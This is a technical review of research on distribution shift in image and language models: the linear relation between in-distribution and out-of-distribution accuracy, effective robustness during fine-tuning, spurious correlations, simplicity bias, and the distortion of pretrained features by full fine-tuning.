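In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes.

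The rescaling is the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the ends of the scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracies could hold only over a limited range. On the rescaled axes,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + c$$

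where the slope $s$ and the intercept $c$ depend on the pair of datasets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
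| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs (pretrained models) | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The accuracies of these models range from near chance to above 90%, so a fit with an $R^2$ close to 1 can still have sizeable errors. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted a line to the raw accuracies of 66 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.988, but its largest error was 4.4 points. When they used the probit scale, $R^2$ rose to 0.998 and the largest error fell to one point.

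For some shifts, a line does not usefully predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. On CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when the shift was added Gaussian noise, compared with 0.990 for fog.

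Pretraining on other data sometimes moves models off the line. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the same line as networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the networks did better on the rebuilt test set than the line predicted. On iWildCam, even the fine-tuned networks followed a different trend from those trained from scratch.

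### Partly trained models

Miller and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 models after every epoch, for up to 350 epochs. The checkpoints fell on the line already fitted to the other models, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. They found the same result on four other shifts, including fog and the satellite images. For these shifts, training longer moves a model along the line, much as adding training data or changing the network's size does.

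A model can stay on the line while the gap between its two accuracies widens and then narrows. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a similar line for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues. They rescaled accuracy with the log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which fitted slightly better than the probit. Their line has slope 0.8318 and intercept −0.4736, which gives these predictions:

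| ID accuracy | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 38.4% | 55.8% | 66.4% | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| Gap in points | 11.6 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| OOD divided by ID | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

As ID accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, OOD accuracy rises 0.87 points for each point of ID accuracy. From 90% to 95%, it rises 1.67 points for each point, close to the slope of 1.69 that Recht and colleagues found in raw accuracies. If the gap between ID and OOD accuracy widens early in a run and narrows later, both changes may therefore be ordinary progress along one curve.

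### Why the points line up

Mania and Sra explain the line by the similarity of models' predictions. Suppose three models have increasing accuracy, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones get right. Let $p_2$ be the share of ID images that the second model gets right and the first gets wrong, and $p_3$ the share that the third gets right and the second gets wrong. Let $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the same shares for shifted images. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, the slope is $q_2/p_2$ from the first model to the second and $q_3/p_3$ from the second to the third, so the three points lie on one line if these ratios are equal.

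The argument needs two premises. One is that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. The probability of this is called the dominance probability, and for the 66 ImageNet models it was always below 0.09 and for 76% of pairs below 0.05. The other premise is that the shift changes the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers only moderately. If a pattern such as "only the best model is right" has probability $p$ on ID data and $q$ on shifted data, then

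$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, $q$ is always between 0.69 and 1.38 times $p$, to within one percentage point. The premise does not limit how many images all three models get right or all get wrong, because these images move the three points up or down together.

Mania and Sra show with examples that their guarantee needs both premises. In one example, three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. If the shift can be any size, their OOD accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. If the shift is no larger than the one measured for ImageNetV2 but the models make their mistakes independently, the middle model can still be 16 points off. When both premises hold, it can be at most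 5.5 points off.

Real models satisfy the first premise only approximately. With dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, the bound for these three accuracies grows to 8.4 points, or 4.2 points from the best-placed line. Real models miss the probit line by at most one point, so the theory explains the rough alignment better than it explains the precision. Mania and Sra think the probit scale may work so well partly by coincidence, since two straight segments in raw accuracies fit almost as well. They also do not explain why models make such similar predictions. The argument applies to the checkpoints of one run if later checkpoints rarely misclassify images that earlier ones got right.

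A simple model by Miller and colleagues leads directly to the probit scale. It has two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs in $d$ dimensions are normally distributed around $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\!\left(\theta \cdot \mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\right)$. The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and moves the mean a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

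$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This holds for weights from any point in training, as long as they contain no information about $\Delta$. Pretraining data could supply such information, which would let a pretrained model be above the line.

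The model also suggests why Gaussian noise breaks the trend. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, and adding noise of equal strength in every direction changes these proportions. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* proves that, for a broader class of models, the relation between ID and OOD performance is monotonic, though not always linear, as the regularization strength or the number of training examples changes.

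### A lead that disappears during fine-tuning

Effective robustness is the height of a model above the line. In the notation of Andreassen and colleagues,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\bigr)$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are ID and OOD accuracy, and $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the fit over other models predicts from ID accuracy $x$. A model with 80% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on CIFAR-10.1 has an effective robustness of 2.6 points, because the fit predicts 66.4%. Fully trained models with more than one point are rare.

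Andreassen and colleagues measured this quantity after every epoch of fine-tuning. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and several residual networks, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They did the same with larger residual networks from a family called Big Transfer (BiT), some of them pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They also fine-tuned JFT-pretrained BiT networks on ImageNet and used three shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions).

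The pretrained networks' effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks with the same architectures but trained from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any epoch, consistent with Miller and colleagues' checkpoints. Changing the learning rate or replacing cross-entropy with squared error made little difference.

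In these runs, ID and OOD accuracy usually kept rising together while effective robustness disappeared. If the network in the example above ends with 95% on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1, its OOD accuracy has risen by almost 19 points while its effective robustness has dropped from 2.6 points to zero. Someone who needs the most accurate model on shifted images would still choose the final checkpoint.

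Part of the decline on CIFAR-10.1 may occur because highly accurate models have little room to rise above the fitted line. At 99% ID accuracy, the line predicts 96.6% on CIFAR-10.1, so a model could be at most 2.4 points above it without doing better on the shifted images than on the familiar ones. This explanation is less likely for ImageNetV2, because the best ImageNet model that Mania and Sra studied had 83% accuracy, where the corresponding line leaves about 10 points of room.

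The peak was generally higher for networks pretrained on more images or more varied ones, and for larger networks, although the smallest BiT network was an exception to both patterns. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images also raised the peak but lowered ID accuracy. Training only the last layer produced about the same rise and fall as training the whole network. Last-layer training leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so damage to those features, a common explanation for poor OOD accuracy after fine-tuning, can't be the whole cause.

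Andreassen and colleagues connect the peak to Mania and Sra's theory. At its peak, a JFT-pretrained network had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard ImageNet models, so the images it misclassified often differed from the ones they misclassified. It correctly classified about 10% of the images that every standard model got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, its dominance probabilities were similar to those of the standard models. The shift still satisfied the closeness premise, which suggests that the network left the line because its predictions differed from those of the standard models.

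Unusual predictions don't guarantee effective robustness, however. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had close to zero effective robustness after researchers fitted a classifier to it on ImageNet, yet its dominance probabilities remained higher than normal. The theory's conditions guarantee that models lie near a line, but a model may also lie near it without meeting them.

None of the attempts to preserve effective robustness worked. Fine-tuning a residual network on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. One attempt mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, which kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Forgetting the pretraining task therefore does not fully explain the decline.

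### Two measures with the same name

Whether robustness rises or falls late in training can depend on how it is defined. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses the term effective robustness for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. In the earlier CIFAR-10 table, this ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.92 for a model that stays exactly on the line and so has no effective robustness in the original sense.

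Ponnock trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on 100 ImageNet classes and saved them every five epochs. The networks started from random parameters, but an extra loss term made them copy a pretrained teacher's attention maps, which show which patches draw information from which others. In one run, from epoch 119 to epoch 174, ID accuracy rose by 1.2 points and the ratio, averaged over four shifted test sets, rose by 3.5 points. Across 15 runs that stopped at different times, those that stopped later tended to have a higher ratio (correlation 0.978). When Ponnock instead measured distance from a fitted line, the trend was negative, because OOD accuracy rose by less than the line predicted. Andreassen and colleagues found the same pattern late in fine-tuning.

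These runs also show that similar models with the same ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy. At an ID accuracy of about 82.5%, three runs that differed only in random seed had ratios from 0.437 to 0.480. The learning-rate schedule may also matter. In a single comparison, a fine-tuned checkpoint from the middle of its schedule had a ratio 2.0 points higher than a finished model with almost the same ID accuracy.

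### Best epochs on a flat curve

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) follows an 18-layer residual network through training on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and divides the training into three phases. Up to about epoch 5, loss falls on both training and test images. From epoch 5 to epoch 10, training accuracy rises from 91% to 98%, but test loss starts to increase as the network becomes overconfident. After epoch 10, the network memorizes the remaining training images and its confidence keeps growing. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten seeds.

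| Epoch | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 81% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 68% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 66% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 56% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

The CIFAR-10.1 row agrees well with the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues. The line predicts accuracies of 67.5% and 70.0% from the in-distribution accuracies at epochs 5 and 100, and the measured values are 68% and 71%.

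For one seed, Şimşek and colleagues also report that accuracy peaked at epoch 170 on CIFAR-10, 120 on CIFAR-10.1, 84 on CIFAR-10.2 and 57 on CINIC-10. They argue that these differences challenge the practice of using ID accuracy to choose when to stop training. From these four epochs alone, accuracy seems to start falling sooner on harder test sets.

The table gives little support for that reading. On CINIC-10, average accuracy is 57% at epochs 10, 50 and 100, with no visible decline after epoch 57. On the other three sets, accuracy rises by at most two points after epoch 10. When a curve is this flat, small fluctuations determine which epoch has the highest accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so 20 answers change its accuracy by one point. If the four best epochs fell in random order, they would match the order of difficulty one time in 24.

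In this run, the best checkpoint on familiar data was not exactly the best on any of the shifted sets, but that doesn't mean choosing it would lose much accuracy on them. To establish a real difference in timing, researchers would need to find the same order across many seeds and measure how much lower accuracy on shifted data is at the best epoch for familiar data than at the best epoch for shifted data.

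Şimşek and colleagues offer stronger evidence about why the shifted scores are lower. They averaged the predictions of several networks and measured how evenly the probability was spread over the classes, then averaged this over training to get a confusion score for each image. The mean score was 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the other three sets. They then reweighted the networks' ID accuracy at each level of confusion to match the mix of levels in each shifted set. This predicted accuracy well on CIFAR-10.1 but less well on CINIC-10, which has more mislabelled images. CIFAR-10.1 therefore acts much like the original test set with a larger share of hard images. This change in proportions is also the kind of moderate shift that Mania and Sra's argument requires.

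### Tests since 2025

The line still describes average scores well on many benchmarks, and a similar relationship holds for language model losses. Recent work has raised more doubt about whether an average over a whole test set is the right measure.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses across more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models. For two datasets $x$ and $y$, they fitted

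$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are one checkpoint's losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are estimates of the lowest losses attainable, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. The fit was generally good, but on some datasets it was worse at high losses, which mostly come from checkpoints early in training.

Model size, context length, optimizer settings and even the switch from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, had almost no effect on the curve relating validation loss to test loss. The pretraining data had a large effect. Two Mamba models of the same size, one trained on general web text (C4) and the other on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), had similar average validation losses, 3.61 and 3.63, but their average losses on five question-answering tests were 4.75 and 3.88. A language model's loss on familiar text therefore predicts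 its loss elsewhere only among models trained on the same data.

These are losses on the correct answers, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. One model's loss on a science test followed the curve although its accuracy never exceeded chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had no clean pairs of ID and OOD sets, so their result resembles the line in image classification but doesn't test it directly. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) supports the same general point. With code as the shifted data, ID loss predicted OOD loss better than several geometric measures of the models' hidden states and readout matrices did.

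Accuracy changes less regularly when language models are fine-tuned on very few examples. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model's OOD accuracy swung widely during a fine-tuning run, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model's did not. ID accuracy moved with some of these swings but not others.

Pooling can also hide failures. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on nine-tenths of a shifted test set and falls from 60% to 40% on the remaining tenth. Its overall OOD accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, which hides the drop. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did not do better. The groups they found were semantically coherent, which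 matters because a search like this can turn up some groups by chance. In an example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks show a linear relation between ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data because their shifts leave harmful spurious correlations intact. If so, a strong relation on such a benchmark is weak evidence that higher ID accuracy will help under a shift that breaks those spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) even found that higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data for networks that had fitted noisy labels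 completely, though not for networks stopped before that point.

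## Why gains on the training distribution may not transfer

A network can raise its ID accuracy by learning something that holds only in the training distribution. Researchers have offered three explanations. The network may rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not under the shift. It may learn simple features before complex ones, so that its OOD accuracy at a given checkpoint depends on which features it has learned by then. Fine-tuning may also distort good features learned in pretraining. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run.

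### One core feature and one spurious feature

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the distinction by splitting an input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Given the label $y$, the core part has the same distribution in training and test data, while the distribution of the spurious part changes:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \ne p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$$

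Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each example has two features that each indicate one of the classes. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time on all data. The spurious feature matches it 90% of the time on in-distribution (ID) data and 30% of the time on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The features are independent given the label. A classifier that uses only the core feature has 80% accuracy on both kinds of data. If it switches to the spurious feature, its ID accuracy rises to 90% and its OOD accuracy falls to 30%.

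The best in-distribution predictor uses both features. By Bayes' rule, the core feature adds $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to the log-odds of the class it points to, and the spurious feature adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If the features agree, the predictor's confidence is 36/37, or 0.973. If they disagree, it predicts the class that the spurious feature points to, with a confidence of 9/13, or 0.692.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of ID data | Share of OOD data | Answer | Confidence |
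|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.72 | 0.24 | Right | 0.973 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.18 | 0.06 | Right | 0.692 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.56 | Wrong | 0.692 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.14 | Wrong | 0.973 |

On ID data, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, and average confidence is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90. On OOD data, accuracy is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, but average confidence is 0.38 × 0.973 + 0.62 × 0.692 = 0.80. This predictor is perfectly calibrated on ID data, so its OOD overconfidence doesn't come from logits that have grown too large, and temperature scaling fitted on ID data would leave the predictor unchanged.

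The damage depends on the size of the shift. Switching from the core feature to the spurious one raises accuracy on any test set where the spurious feature matches the label more than 80% of the time. If the feature matched 85% of the time on OOD data, the switch would raise OOD accuracy by 5 points, half the ID gain. A network can therefore rely heavily on a spurious feature and still improve on mildly shifted data.

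The order of learning also affects whether gains transfer. The table below gives each predictor's accuracy and loss, with confidence set to the best value for in-distribution (ID) data.

| Features used | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID NLL | OOD NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spurious only | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| Both | 90% | 30% | 0.25 | 1.19 |

If a network learns the core feature first, its OOD accuracy falls when it learns the spurious one. If it learns the spurious feature first and then adds the core one, its OOD loss improves from 1.64 to 1.19, but its OOD accuracy stays at 30%. For OOD accuracy to rise as well, the core feature must become more reliable than the spurious one. Suppose the core feature is complex, and the network eventually extracts it well enough to match the label 95% of the time. The best ID predictor then follows the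 core feature whenever the two features disagree. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on ID data and from 30% to 95% on OOD data.

Colored MNIST is a set of digit images whose colours are correlated with their labels. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version in which the correlation is strong in two groups of images and reversed in a third. Networks trained with standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups and poor accuracy on the third.

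### Do spurious features explain declines in real data?

Spurious features can explain a fall in OOD accuracy during training only if the training data contain such a feature, the network relies on it more as ID accuracy rises, and the shift makes it misleading enough to outweigh whatever else the network learns. Plenty of evidence supports the first condition. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists examples from earlier work, including image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb. The other two conditions are harder to establish because OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy on most benchmarks.

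Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the opposite pattern in Camelyon17, a set of tumour slides from several hospitals. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds and froze every layer except the last. They then retrained that layer from scratch for 1 to 10 epochs, using ten seeds per network, which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly all of the ten networks, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell with more epochs. The changes were small, and in close-up plots for one of the unseen hospitals, both accuracies varied by only about two points.

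To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. For classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_{24}$ that take the network's features $h$ as input, the loss was

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

summed over the training images. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes in $h$. These classifiers had ID accuracies from about 70% to nearly 100%. For some of the networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

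Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises because of how they chose models. When they pooled all ten networks but plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, ID accuracies were similar and OOD accuracies varied widely, so the points formed a vertical line and the decline was no longer visible. Choosing models by ID accuracy also hides any trade-off, because it discards models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. They mainly criticize a large comparison by Wenzel and colleagues (2022), which reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

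In the final version of the paper, Teney and colleagues added five datasets and recorded accuracy on both familiar and shifted data at every epoch for ten seeds. They count four of the five datasets as showing an inverse correlation between the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Task | OOD measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign abstracts to 172 subject categories | Different time period | Clear trade-off |
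| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Worst combination of bird and background | Inverse pattern |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst combination of label and topic | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, very little when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Different time period | Mostly positive, small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
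| MIMIC-Readmission | Predict a patient's return to hospital | Different time period | Mostly positive |

"Four out of five" overstates the result. Yearbook is mostly a positive case, and Waterbirds is synthetic because its creators deliberately linked birds to backgrounds in the training data. The abstracts are the best evidence that a natural shift can produce a clear trade-off.

Defenders of the usual positive trend can also point out that the most striking Camelyon17 results came from training with a penalty that ordinary training doesn't include. Teney and colleagues showed that a trade-off is possible, but said in 2022 that they did not know how common it is. Most domain generalization benchmarks still show the positive trend, although Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this to the shifts chosen for the benchmarks.

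A shift may also be harmful on only part of a test set, as the study of aggregation by Salaudeen and colleagues suggests. They searched each test set for examples on which higher ID accuracy didn't help, then measured the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on those examples with models that weren't used in the search. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On PACS, where the shift is from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often.

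These correlations compare separately trained models, so they don't show that any one network got worse on those images as it trained. A negative correlation also doesn't identify the feature responsible. For most of the datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues could not reliably identify what the selected images had in common.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* provides the strongest evidence that spurious features alone do not explain why gains fail to transfer. More than 400 networks were trained on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When the training labels were correct, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, despite the spurious correlation. The relation reversed only for networks that had fitted noisy labels, apparently because they used irrelevant features to memorize the wrong labels, and the shift changed those features. In a linear version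 of the experiment with noisy labels, adding training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

The two-feature example is consistent with this result. Its best ID predictor relies on the spurious feature only because the core feature is wrong 20% of the time. If the core feature matched every label, the best predictor would use it and lose no accuracy under the shift.

Even if a network relies on a spurious feature, results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared remedies across datasets and found that their scores on the benchmarks Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. A remedy can also introduce a new shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models on examples of spurious correlations. As the number of kinds of correlation in the training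 data grew, the models improved on kinds they had not seen but got worse on ordinary examples.

Spurious features also make OOD failures hard to detect without labels. In the two-feature example, estimating OOD accuracy from average confidence would give 80%, when the actual accuracy is 30%. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that existing methods for predicting OOD performance failed on datasets whose groups had strong spurious correlations, but worked much better on groups without such correlations.

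### Which features a network learns first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones are available. It matters for transfer because spurious features are often the simpler ones. For example, the background of a photograph may be easier to recognize than the shape of the animal in front of it.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on only one of the 250 features in a synthetic dataset. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the one the network used needed a much simpler decision boundary than the other 249. Randomizing that feature reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while randomizing the other 249 had no effect on it.

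A classifier that combined all 250 features could have had a larger margin, but Lyu and Li's theorem allows a network with several layers to converge to a solution with a smaller margin.

The main weakness of the 2020 experiments is their artificial features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had used such datasets because they lacked a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyses training from very small initial weights, where a few neurons come to determine the network's behaviour. It also hypothesises that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias and makes the network harder to fine-tune later. If so, a late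 checkpoint could be a worse starting point for new tasks than an earlier one.

More training data can overcome the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, in two parts:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the model} + \text{length of the labels given the model}$$

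Using a complex feature adds bits to the description of the model but reduces the bits needed to encode the labels. The saving grows with the number of examples, while the number of bits needed to describe the feature stays the same. In the two-feature example, adding the core feature to the spurious one lowers ID NLL by 0.073 nats, or about 0.105 bits, per label. If the core feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, adding it shortens the total description after about 9,500 examples. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks changed features in the same order as the best compressors.

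This prediction concerns the number of different training examples, not the number of training steps, so it applies most directly to checkpoints of a model that sees new data throughout training. It doesn't imply that more data always helps under a shift. A network adds the core feature when doing so shortens the description of the training labels, but in the first version of the example, the spurious feature still determines every answer.

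Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for eight epochs to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tracked a shortcut during training, which is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The shortcut correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". After each epoch, they recorded the probability of the correct label on the training data (MNLI), on held-out MNLI examples and on WNLI, a dataset built from sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

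Training examples that contradict the shortcut were hard to learn. Some stayed hard, while on others the model's probability for the correct label changed a lot between epochs. By epoch 8, many examples of both kinds were easy for the model, so it had learned more than the shortcut. This fits the idea that networks learn simple rules first.

The results on WNLI are harder to interpret. Among pairs where the answer was yes, word overlap became more strongly correlated with the probability of the correct label during training, which suggests growing reliance on the shortcut. Yet many WNLI examples that support the shortcut stayed hard throughout training, when they should be easy for a model that follows it. Adila and Kang call their evidence preliminary and say that another property of the sentences could explain the correlation. The main results also come from a single random seed. Overall,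 the results are better evidence about what RoBERTa learned on MNLI than about why it failed on WNLI.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that examples that match a spurious correlation can still be told apart from the rest after the network has fitted them all. Their training losses no longer differ, but the network classifies the matching examples by a shared rule and fits the rest more or less individually, without replacing the shortcut with a better general rule. A fixed change to the input therefore flips its answers far more often on the rest. On Waterbirds, using this test to rebalance the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for rebalancing with the true group labels.

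Under simplicity bias, OOD accuracy may be poor early in training and improve later if the spurious feature is simpler, or start high and then fall if the core feature is simpler. In Teney and colleagues' Camelyon17 experiment, OOD accuracy fell with more epochs, so the classifiers seem to have learned the less reliable features later. To predict the direction for a new dataset, researchers would need to know in advance which features are simple for the network and which will stay predictive after the shift.

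### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

A pretrained network may already have features that work on both familiar and shifted data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, can damage these features. They compare it with linear probing, which keeps the features fixed and trains only the last layer (the head).

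Their argument uses a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. With squared error, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2 \sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input ($x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$), fine-tuning never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, but the head applies to the features along every direction.

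A small example shows why this causes errors. Suppose the correct rule is $y = 20x_1 + 20x_2$, and pretraining has produced the single feature $3x_1 + 3x_2$, which matches this rule up to scale. All the training inputs have $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing sets the head to 20/3 and recovers the correct rule for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning starts with the head $v$ at zero. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 3 because no training input uses it. The weight $b$ on $x_1$ grows together with the head. With very small steps, $v^2 - b^2$ keeps its initial value of −9, so training ends at $v = 4$ and $b = 5$, where the product $vb$ reaches the required 20. The network then computes $20x_1 + 12x_2$. It makes no errors on the training distribution but predicts 12 instead of 20 for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

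Stopping early would not help. During training, the coefficient of $x_2$ is three times the head, so it rises from 0 to 12 without reaching 20. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data include directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher OOD error than linear probing throughout training. But when the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower ID error because, unlike linear probing, it can adjust the features to fit the training data.

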